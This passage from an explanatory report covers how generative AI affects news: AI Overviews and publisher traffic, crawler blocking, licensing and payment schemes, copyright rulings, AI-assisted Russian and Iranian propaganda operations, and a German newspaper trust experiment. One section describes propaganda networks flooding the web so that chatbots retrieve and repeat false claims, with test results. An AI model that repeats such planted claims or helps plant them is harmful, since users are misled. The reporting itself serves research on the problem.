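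Google's Reid has also argued that Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", in which somebody opens a page, gets a quick fact and leaves. Engadget's *Google* quotes the company as saying that the remaining clicks "are more valuable".

Agarwal and Sen tested in their June revision whether Overviews absorbed mostly worthless visits. If so, clicks in the group without Overviews should have looked worse on average, but they looked the same. According to Search Engine Journal, in both groups about four in ten clicks led back to the results page, about 18 percent of visits ended within ten seconds, and people spent about as long on the sites they opened. The extra clicks that came from hiding the Overview made up 40 percent of that group's clicks on the affected searches. If they had been twice as likely as the others to end within ten seconds, the group's average would have been about 25 percent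 rather than 18, a gap the researchers should have been able to see. Google may still be right about purchases or subscriptions, which the study did not measure.

### What publishers did before Overviews

Large news publishers had worried about AI for eighteen months before Overviews arrived. Zhao and Berman studied how 30 of them, including CNN, the *New York Times* and ESPN, responded between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and May 2024.

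The most common response was to block AI companies' crawlers by adding a line to robots.txt, a public file listing pages that crawlers should not visit, which crawlers can ignore. The researchers used archived copies of these files to date each publisher's first block of an AI crawler. About 75 percent of the 30 publishers blocked one of OpenAI's crawlers at some point from mid-2023 on, compared with fewer than 10 percent of large retailers.

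Zhao and Berman then compared the change in visits at each publisher that blocked crawlers with the change over the same weeks at publishers that had not yet blocked them or never did. Within six weeks of blocking, visits were about 7 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The estimate was 7.1 percent with Similarweb's data, 6.7 percent with Semrush's and 6.3 percent with Comscore's records of browsing by American households. Because Comscore's panel consists of people, its estimate suggests that the publishers did not lose only visits from machines.

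The three estimates agree closely, but each is imprecise. With Similarweb's data, the true fall could plausibly be from 1 to 13 percent, and with Comscore's it could be zero. After about 20 weeks, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They found no clear effect on sites outside the top 50.

The researchers checked for other explanations of the fall in visits. Publishers whose visits had recently fallen were no more likely to block, and before the blocking, visits had moved in parallel at publishers that blocked and those that didn't. When the researchers assigned blocking dates at random, they almost never found a fall as large. Of the 24 publishers that eventually blocked, 19 changed nothing else in the file at around the same time, and the other five did not change their rules for search engines.

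It is still hard to see how blocking could have reduced visits so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But OpenAI's main crawler, GPTBot, collects text for training future models, and a block in the autumn of 2023 could not remove a newspaper's articles from a model that OpenAI had already trained. Chatbots also sent publishers very few visitors at the time. Only six publishers never blocked, and most of the others blocked within a few months of one another, so an unrelated difference between the two groups could have produced the same result. There is no sign that blocking increased visits, although some publishers probably did it to strengthen their position in licensing talks rather than to win readers.

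The researchers also checked whether publishers had used the new tools to put out more articles. They counted the building blocks in the code of publishers' home pages and compared the changes with those at the 100 largest retail sites. Interactive elements such as buttons and forms grew by 68 percent relative to the retailers, and the code for advertising and tracking grew by 50 percent. The number of blocks that hold articles did not grow and may have fallen. The researchers also counted the addresses that the Internet Archive had saved for each site and found no growth in text pages, though there were many more images.

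Zhao and Berman interpret this as a move towards things that a language model cannot easily copy. That may be partly right, but a button can belong to a cookie notice or a subscription offer as well as to an interactive map, and the increase in pictures and video was not clearly larger than at the retailers. The growth in advertising code suggests that publishers were also trying to earn more from each remaining visitor. Unlike the content farms, these large publishers did not multiply their pages.

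The publishers also kept looking for journalists. Monthly job postings fell for every kind of work as the hiring boom after the pandemic ended, but postings for writers, editors and producers fell more slowly than the rest, so their share rose. A posting shows only that an employer wanted to hire someone, and the figures do not count people who lost their jobs. The *Washington Post*, one of the 30 publishers, made mass layoffs nearly two years after Overviews arrived.

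## Paying publishers for what AI systems read

Publishers that are losing visits to AI answers want AI companies to pay them directly. They can charge for training models on their articles and for grounding, which means fetching current pages when someone asks a question and having the model base its answer on them. Archives are valuable mainly for training, and fresh news mainly for grounding.

### Licences for large publishers

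OpenAI and a few other companies pay some large publishers a fixed sum, however often their models draw on the publisher's work. The two sides agree which articles the company may use and for what. Most keep the price secret. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its parent company, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly as credits for OpenAI's products. A year later it reported that Amazon was paying the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, nearly 1 percent of the Times company's revenue.

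Each contract needs its own negotiation, so an AI company has little reason to approach a town paper. The other schemes are meant to reduce the cost of arranging payment, so that small sums are worth paying.

### Charging by the page or by the answer

Cloudflare, whose network delivers pages for about a fifth of all websites, began testing a system in July 2025 that lets sites charge AI crawlers. A site's owner sets a price per page and chooses whether to let each AI company's crawler in free, charge it or block it. When a paying crawler requests a page, Cloudflare sends back the price. If the crawler repeats the request and accepts the price, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the AI company and passes the money to the site's owner. Amazon offers a similar system. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues point out in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) that both systems let publishers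 set a price but don't help them work out what a page is worth.

The toll also charges for fetching a page, not for using it, so a company that stores the page can use it in thousands of answers after paying once. The toll is of little use against Google, which uses the same crawler for ordinary search and AI Overviews, so a publisher that blocked the crawler would disappear from search.

Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace charges AI developers by use. According to Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), publishers set their terms, AI developers choose material for particular kinds of question, and publishers earn money based on the "delivered value" and see reports on how developers used their work. The marketplace replaces separate contracts between each publisher and each AI company. Microsoft promises to admit publishers of all sizes,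 but the partners it named in February were large ones such as the Associated Press and Condé Nast. The announcement doesn't include prices or an explanation of how Microsoft measures value.

### Google's two pilots

When Google put advertisements into AI Overviews in October 2024, it told reporters that it would not share the income with the publishers it cited (Fortune, 2024). It now runs two payment pilots, one of which is a news licensing pilot with about 400 publishers, including CNN and the *Financial Times*, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

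*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes Google's "AI contribution pilot". Publishers join through Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners, which then shows them a monthly payment amount. Google pays only when it judges that a page contributed significantly to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or its Gemini chatbot. It pays nothing for pages it only links to or uses to check a finished answer. Google has not disclosed the formula.

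Google pays about 100 publishers for AI Overviews, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Schwartz (2026) quotes the report's payment figures in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*. For several small and mid-sized sites, the payments come to less than 0.1 percent of advertising revenue. Some smaller sites have earned less than $1,000 over several months, one publisher made $50,000 to $60,000 in its first few months, and one that joined early earns more than $1 million a year. Payments tend to be higher for subjects with keen readers and few competing pages, such as anime and gaming, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*.

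### Payment for each fact

In October 2026 Mobius and colleagues proposed a method for dividing the money that anyone could check. Eight of the fifteen authors work at Microsoft, whose marketplace needs such a rule. Their unit is a "lego block", a single fact or comment. A language model splits every article into blocks as soon as a crawler finds it. A news block records something that happened, such as a vote, and a commentary block records an opinion, a reaction or some context. Software then merges blocks with the same meaning, so a fact that twenty outlets reported becomes one index entry listing all twenty and when each published it. The model writes its answers from these blocks and marks the ones it used, and the index shows whom to pay.

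Every block in an answer is worth the same, and Mobius and colleagues compare three ways of dividing that value. An equal split gives a publisher

(1/n) × Σ 1/(number of publishers that carried the block)

where n is the number of blocks in the answer and the sum runs over those the publisher carried. A first-publication rule gives a block's whole value to whoever published it first. The "completer" rule treats an answer with a missing block as worthless. It imagines the publishers arriving in random order and pays the one whose arrival makes the answer complete, averaged over all possible orders. Publishers with material nobody else has do best under it.

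They tested the rules on answers to 1,974 searches that people made on June 28, 2026, about the war between the United States and Iran. The pages came from 1,375 publishers, 137 of which they had classed as "premium", meaning established outlets with large newsgathering operations.

| | Equal split | First publication | Completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money going to premium publishers | 41.9% | 46.3–49.6% | 49.6% |
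| Share going to the 50 best-paid publishers | 50.1% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Publishers that carried a used block but earned nothing | 0% | 34.6% | 12.3% |

Paying whoever published first moves only 4 to 8 percent of the money to the established newsrooms and leaves a third of the contributing publishers with no reason to join. It also depends on publication times, which are often missing or imprecise. One specialised information site ranked 95th under the equal split but 4th under this rule, and Mobius and colleagues think its timestamps were the reason. Publishing first also does not prove that an outlet found the story.

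A simpler system would credit only the pages retrieved for each question. Most blocks then appear to have a single source, and all three rules produce nearly the same payments. Mobius and colleagues see this as a reason to index everything. But premium publishers got about 54 percent of the money under the simpler system, more than under any rule with the full index, so the big newsrooms might well prefer it.

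### What a town paper would earn

Suppose a town paper had 500,000 visits a month, 180,000 of them from Google, and earned $10 in advertising per thousand visits, or $5,000 a month. If Overviews cut its Google visits by a sixth, as the experiment described earlier suggests, the paper would lose 30,000 visits and $300 a month.

Suppose 12,000 people a month ask a chatbot about a school closure, and the AI company pays half a cent per answer, or $60 a month. The answer has two parts. The first covers the council's vote, which the town paper reported first and a broadcaster and an AI-written site repeated. The second covers why rural schools close and draws on an interview that only a magazine has.

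| Payment a month | Equal split | First publication | Completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town paper | $10 | $30 | $5 |
| Broadcaster | $10 | $0 | $5 |
| AI-written site | $10 | $0 | $5 |
| Magazine | $30 | $30 | $45 |

An equal split would halve the paper's share to $5 if three more AI-written sites rewrote the story, so it would give content farms another way to earn money from other people's reporting. It also favours opinion over reporting, because in the test a news block had 35 publishers on average and a commentary block about six.

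The same paper's income under the other schemes depends on prices that are mostly guesses here.

| Scheme | Assumption | Income a month |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 1 percent of income, about what Amazon pays the *Times* | $47 |
| Toll per crawl | Five companies fetch 160 new stories once each, at 1 cent | $8 |
| Payment by use | The paper is the only source for the 12,000 answers | $60 |
| Google's contribution pilot | Less than 0.1 percent of advertising income | under $5 |

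Even all four together would bring in at most $120 of the $300 the paper had lost. At a cent a page, the paper would need 30,000 paid fetches a month to make up the full loss from tolls alone.

### Who can afford to refuse

Prices stay low partly because AI companies can usually find the same fact elsewhere. Only 10.5 percent of the news blocks in the test had a single publisher, compared with 49.3 percent of the commentary blocks. News of a war attracts unusually many reporters, while a town paper may be the only outlet at a council meeting. But once another site rewrites the paper's story, a crawler can read that version instead. McKay and Spina (2026) warn in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* that AI systems may rely more on poor sources when trusted publishers block them. That would make the answers worse but might not earn the publishers anything, and the large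 news sites that blocked crawlers after 2023 seem to have lost visits.

Large publishers can also sue. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and spent $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024. A new novelist or newsletter writer cannot afford that, and withholding one writer's work would not make a chatbot noticeably worse. Small publishers would have more bargaining power if they withheld their work together, but competitors who agree to do this risk breaking competition law.

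### The British opt-out and the European inquiry

In 2025 publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search, as a researcher explained in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). On June 3, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers refuse AI use of their work while staying in search. Google must also credit publishers with clear links when its AI does use their work. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the right to refuse covers training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and grounding, and Google may not rank a site lower for using it. Google has nine months to comply. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google began testing an opt-out switch for British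 sites on the day of the order and plans to extend it worldwide.

The order lets publishers opt out but does not set a price for using their content. Many publishers had asked for separate controls over training, fine-tuning and grounding, so that they could sell permission for each. Several also wanted to choose between AI Overviews and AI Mode, because they feared that Google would make them accept one to appear in the other. The CMA has not yet seen a convincing case for such detailed controls. Publishers who opt out get no visits from the AI features.

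Publishers who opt out of Google's AI Overviews could also lose the new payments, because Google has reportedly threatened to exclude them from its pilot deals (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). If it did, publishers could not use the opt-out to bargain for a better price within the pilots. The CMA says it may bring forward further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

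The European Commission opened its own antitrust investigation in December 2025. Abu-Fadel reports that it is examining whether Google should compensate publishers and whether publishers can refuse to let AI use their content without losing their place in search. In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta has dismissed antitrust claims against Google by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, and by the homework-help company Chegg.

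### What American judges have decided about copyright

AI companies need to buy licences only if using the work without one is illegal. In the United States that depends largely on fair use, a defence for which courts weigh, among other things, the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original. Trial judges disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defence of a start-up that had copied Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. He counted the possible market for AI training data among the markets harmed by the copying.

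In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use and that authors had no right to a market in training licences. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria agreed that authors had no right to that market but, as described earlier, left room for an argument about market flooding. Alsup rejected that argument, comparing it to complaining that schools teach children to write.

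Anthropic had also downloaded pirated books. Alsup did not excuse this, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. The settlement covered only books with a timely copyright registration, so the many self-published authors who never register got nothing.

These rulings concern training. AI answers that summarise current news raise a different question, because a summary can replace the article. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon let a group of publishers proceed with a claim over such summaries against the AI company Cohere, without deciding whether they were right. A win would strengthen the position of publishers whose wording or structure reappears in answers, but not of those from whom only facts are taken.

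### Whether the payments could fund reporting

Google could afford to pay websites for the clicks they lose to AI Overviews. Each Overview reduces visits to websites by about 0.23, which is worth roughly a quarter of a cent in advertising. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so if 42 percent of them showed an Overview, as in the experiment, full compensation would cost about $4.8 billion a year. That is 2.4 percent of what Google earned from search advertising in 2024.

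But most of that money would go to shops, forums and recipe sites. By a rough estimate, the fifty biggest American news sites lose 180 million visits a month to Overviews, worth $22 million a year in advertising, or $73 million at the upper limit. The *Times* may already get as much from Amazon alone as all fifty sites lose. American newspapers' annual classified ad income fell by more than $13 billion between 2000 and 2009, so even full compensation would replace very little of what once paid for local reporting.

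Publishers lose subscriptions as well as advertising. If one lost visit in a thousand would have led to a $5-a-month subscription that lasted a year, publishers lose $60 in subscriptions for every $10 in advertising. No payment scheme so far counts these lost subscriptions.

At CT Mirror's cost of $460 a story, the sites that earned less than $1,000 from Google's pilot could each pay for at most two stories, and the publisher that earned $50,000 to $60,000 could pay for about 120. The publisher earning more than $1 million a year could use that money to run a newsroom as large as CT Mirror's, but the pilot doesn't require publishers to spend the money on reporting.

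## A Russian propaganda site that switched to AI

Propagandists don't face the losses that worry newspapers, because whoever wants the message spread pays for it. Cheaper writing lets them publish more articles for the same money, but they still need people to read and believe the articles.

The best-measured case is DCWeekly.org, which posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators used an off-the-shelf template, invented the journalists and took most of the articles from other outlets. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed the site in December 2023. By then the Clemson researchers had downloaded nearly everything on it. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023 in *Generative propaganda*.

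### Before and after September 20, 2023

At first the operators copied articles word for word, except that they sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's. The researchers could trace every one of these articles to a few sites, mainly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT.

The site stopped copying articles word for word on September 20. Searches for sentences from its new articles found no match, but many of the articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story that another outlet had published the same day. One article from September 20 also included a stray note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News.

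Other stray notes showed what the operators had asked for. According to one, the article used "a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians". The model also scored possible source articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose among them, and gave 75 to a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the tax authority.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had from April to about July. Wack and colleagues chose those busier months as the baseline because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, and using those two months would have exaggerated the increase. Based on the totals, the site published roughly 65 to 80 articles a day before the slump and 160 to 195 after the switch. The researchers could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more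 staff.

At its height, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces a week with a team of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DCWeekly published more than that in rewritten articles alone. But copying had been cheap too, and the site was already publishing about 500 articles a week that way. The model probably helped the operators mainly by giving them a wider choice of sources. They no longer needed articles that already had the right slant, since the model could add it to a Fox News story or translate a story from Russian state media.

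### A wider range of subjects

To measure the range of subjects, the researchers used a topic model to divide each article among 28 topics and then calculated the article's entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is a topic's share of the article and the sum runs over all the topics. An article on a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as an article divides more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, that is like going from an article split 92 to 8 between two topics to one split 83 to 17.

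This is weak evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics, because it measures the mix of topics within each article. A site that ran equal numbers of pure war stories and pure football stories would score 0. The change of sources is better evidence, and so is a second test. In that test, another model scored how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fitted each article. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for domestic American news. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They could not tell whether the operators intended this mix.

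### Were the articles as convincing?

The researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and summarized each one's main claim. They recruited Americans through Prolific and kept 880 of the 892 who took part. After reading, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the claim and how credible they found the website.

Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the level among people who had not read them. The copied articles raised it slightly more than the AI-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility was 0.012 higher in the AI period on a scale from 0 to 1. The published p-value of 0.513 implies a plausible range of −0.02 to +0.05 for the true difference, which rules out a large loss of credibility.

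However, that range accounts for differences between respondents but not for chance in which ten articles were selected. The survey also covered only one subject, and it compared AI articles with copies from partisan sites, not with careful journalism. It supports the claim that, at least on Ukraine, the operators more than doubled their output without a marked loss of persuasiveness.

The measure of persuasion came from an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2024). In that experiment, 43.5 percent of people agreed with a claim after reading propaganda written by GPT-3, compared with 24.4 percent of those who had read nothing, according to *When Agents Persuade* (2026). In both experiments the researchers paid people to read the articles, so neither shows how many would otherwise have come across them.

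### How the stories travelled

Wack and colleagues had no figures for DCWeekly's readership. They think its thousands of rewritten articles served mostly to make it look like a working newsroom. The site's real purpose was to pass off a little over a dozen invented stories as news, most of them about corruption in Ukraine. The best known was that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The wider operation also placed its stories with outlets in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt.

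A dozen or so invented stories can thus matter more than thousands of rewritten articles if someone with an audience shares them. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that in 2024 Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, said AI did not help propagandists with their main problem, distribution. OpenAI had found no meaningful increase in their reach from using its tools.

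Two operations that OpenAI reported in October 2026 spread further than most. OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond their own accounts, and few get more than a 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

The Russian group ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented director called Mia Clark. It hired local researchers, who wrote most of what it published and apparently did not know who they were working for. The group used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. In one clip, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

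The Iranian group invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, including one outlet with almost 2 million Facebook followers. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in a small Florida newspaper, according to Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*. The group used ChatGPT to polish the articles and pitches, and to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

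Both operations depended mostly on false identities and placement in real outlets. OpenAI wrote that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". AI did make it easier to invent a foreign freelancer with polished English, as it had for the author of the fake essays in Wired. However, OpenAI assigned the impact ratings itself, and an official denial shows that a rumour reached the authorities, not that people believed it. Many of the planted Iranian articles also drew few reactions.

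### Writing for chatbots

Propagandists could avoid having to find readers by writing for chatbots, which already have users and may repeat the claims to them. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russia's version of events, "we can actually change worldwide AI".

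Such material can reach a chatbot in its training data or through the pages it looks up while answering. There is some evidence for the first route, but it concerns governments that dominate the media in a whole language, while obscure English websites have far more competition. CSMaP's *State media control influences large language models* reports that an open model gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions after further training on news scripted by the Chinese state. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of web text in Uyghur.

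Most tests of Russian material concern the second route, and their results differ widely. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims from the Pravda network and reported that the answers repeated them 33 percent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions and had counted as repetitions some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions repeatedly, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported the false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or alongside conflicting reports.

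Nearly all of those citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that only Pravda had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than deliberate manipulation. The two explanations overlap more than their title suggests. When a propagandist makes up an event, nobody else has reported it at first, so the invention itself creates a data void.

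The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit group, tested such cases in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated a contested claim in about 70 percent of them. Many of those answers named the source or added a caution, but Claude stated the claim as true in about 20 percent of all its answers and Mistral in about 34 percent. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude answered that it had found only Russian state reports. Mistral answered yes in one run and that there was no evidence in another.

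Two larger tests used less extreme questions. The British think tank Demos tested AI models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front under EU sanctions. It collected 3,000 answers from five models, according to *AI Manipulation* by Miller, a co-author of the Demos report. About a sixth supported or amplified the claims and 52 percent rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions generated from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

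| Test | Source of the questions | Answers that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | Pravda network's false claims | 33% (repeated) |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Kremlin claims, both famous and obscure | 5% |
| Miller, 2026 | Articles by one sanctioned front | 17% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin propaganda themes | under 10% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Ordinary news about Ukraine | lower still |
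| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 20% and 34% (stated as true) |

The rates depend mostly on how obscure the questions are. Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide to an ordinary conversation about the war, and GDI's shows what can happen when no other sources address a claim. Nobody has published how often people ask about such claims. The chatbots may also have improved. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes surprisingly reassuring results from a 2026 test of 30 false narratives, in which NewsGuard researchers took part, but raises more concern about some AI summaries in search results.

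Blocking known propaganda sites seems to help only a little. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the sites almost vanished from its search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34). Perhaps other sites had already repeated the claims. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) also describes a campaign for Israel's government, in which a marketing firm created a fake American institute that published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

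### Whether more supply matters

People who fear that cheap propaganda will overwhelm readers' judgement rely mainly on experiments. Propaganda written by a model changes readers' minds, and DCWeekly's operators produced more propaganda with AI without making it noticeably less convincing. Repetition is another worry, because people tend to believe a statement more after seeing it several times. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* points out that a model could reword a message for many accounts, whereas earlier campaigns pasted the same text everywhere.

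Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier took the opposite view in a 2023 article for the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They argued that false stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce before AI, and that a small, very active minority read most of them. In their view, adding more would change little, because those readers already have as many as they want and other people seldom see any. Better fakes would not change much either, because crude ones already satisfy the people who want them, and the evidence that personalised messages are powerful is weak. They relied on records of what people read and share. For example, in a study of Twitter during the 2016 American election by Nir Grinberg and colleagues, 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sites.

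The two sides mostly disagree about how many readers an extra article gets. Suppose a site publishes 100 articles with 50 readers each, and each article persuades 19 in 100 of its readers, as in the GPT-3 experiment. The site persuades about 950 people. If it publishes 240 articles and each still gets 50 new readers, it persuades about 2,300. If the 240 articles get only 5,000 readings in total, it still persuades about 950.

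The evidence on human readers supports Simon, Altay and Mercier. DCWeekly succeeded only with a few stories that prominent people repeated, and almost nobody read the Iranian comments. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI raises the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

Their argument is weaker for chatbots, which were not yet a common source of news in 2023. Someone who asks a chatbot about a village in Ukraine isn't looking for propaganda, but the chatbot may base its answer on a single page if no reliable outlet has covered the subject. Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting journalism that would fill such gaps. More gaps appear when local newspapers close and when trusted publishers block AI crawlers.

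## An experiment on trust at the Süddeutsche Zeitung

Even if propaganda campaigns change few minds, they may leave people doubting everything they see. Someone who was fooled by a generated photograph last week has reason to doubt a real one today, even in a careful newspaper. If people come to doubt all news, fewer will pay for it, and the outlets that spend the most on reporting will find it hardest to survive. But a paper that readers already trust could become more valuable to them as other sources become harder to trust.

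The economist Filipe Campante suspected that this second effect might be stronger. In a Nieman Lab article that reappeared on beSpacific as *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, he explained that trustworthiness should gain value as it becomes scarce. To test the idea, he and two other economists, Ruben Durante and Ananya Sen, worked with Felix Hagemeister, a data scientist at the Süddeutsche Zeitung. The Munich daily is Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper and led the reporting on the Panama Papers. In 2024 it sold about 260,000 copies a day and had 285,000 online subscribers.

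### How trust can fall while demand rises

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) models readers who want accurate information. Each outlet sends them a noisy signal about what is happening. The amount of noise is the signal's variance, the average squared distance between the report and the truth. The noisier an outlet, the less people want to read it. Generative AI adds the same amount of noise, Δ, to every outlet, because any of them can fall for a fake. A trustworthy outlet can remove a share α of the added noise by checking, so its noise rises by only (1 − α)Δ.

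For example, suppose readers choose between a newspaper with a noise level of 1 and a social media feed with a noise level of 4. They divide their reading in proportion to accuracy, which is one divided by the noise level. The newspaper then gets 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80 percent, of their reading. Now suppose AI adds 2 to the noise level of both.

| | Newspaper's noise | Feed's noise | Newspaper's share of reading |
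|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| AI, newspaper removes none of the added noise | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| AI, newspaper removes half | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| AI, newspaper removes nine-tenths | 1.2 | 6 | 83% |

In the last row the newspaper has become less reliable, and readers are right to trust it less. They still read it more, because the feed has got worse by a larger proportion. The newspaper gains only if it removes more than three-quarters of the added noise. A newspaper that starts with a bigger lead has to remove a larger share, because a little noise does proportionally more damage to a very accurate outlet. With a starting noise of 0.4, for example, it would have to remove more than nine-tenths.

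The example leaves out people who give up on news altogether. Suppose readers could also spend their time on something unrelated to news that is worth as much to them as the feed was before AI. The newspaper that removes nine-tenths of the noise then gets two-thirds of their time both before and after AI, so it gains nothing. If the other activity is worth more than that, the newspaper's share falls. Whether doubt helps trusted outlets therefore depends partly on how much people need to know what is going on.

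Campante and colleagues also extend the model to let outlets choose their prices and how much they spend on checking. In this version, as misinformation grows, more trustworthy outlets spend more on checking and can charge more, while less trustworthy ones have to cut their prices.

Two other economists, Kranton and McAdams, reach a similar result by a different method in *Social Connectedness and the Market for Information* (2022). They model people who share stories with one another and publishers who earn more when more people see their stories. When outsiders add misinformation, people become more careful about what they share, so bad stories spread less and publishers have more reason to produce good ones. In the published version, *Social Connectedness and Information Markets* (2024), quality is highest when people are neither too closely nor too loosely connected. If everyone shares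 with everyone, bad stories still reach a wide audience.

Neither model includes the visits that publishers lose to AI answers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) include this loss in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*. In their model, news producers depend on consumers' visits for income, and AI threatens that income as well as changing the relative cost of misinformation. A newspaper could therefore become more valuable to its readers while having less money for the checking that makes it valuable.

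### Telling real pictures from generated ones

From February 25 to March 9, 2025, the Süddeutsche Zeitung e-mailed subscribers and showed a pop-up window to 1 percent of its website's visitors, inviting them to take a short quiz. In all, 17,199 people took part, and the software randomly gave each of them one of two versions.

The 8,525 people in the treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether the left one, the right one, both or neither came from AI. The 8,674 in the control group saw three pairs of real news pictures, including the originals that the researchers had altered for the other quiz, and had to say which countries they were taken in. Both groups looked at similar pictures and spent about four minutes on the quiz, but only the treatment group had to think about fakes.

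The control group got 88.4 percent of the answers right. The treatment group got 28 percent, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers, and only about 2 percent of its members got all three pairs right.

Everyone then answered the same questions. In one, readers rated from 0 to 6 how problematic they found it that realistic disinformation was now easy to create and spread. Most people were already very worried, with an average answer of about 5.6. The AI quiz raised the average by 0.22 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for a picture quiz that took a few minutes.

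Trust in news outlets and social networks fell slightly across the board, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| | Trust in the control group | Change after the AI quiz | As a share of the control group's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF, the public broadcasters | 2.8 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| *Bild*, a tabloid | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
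| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

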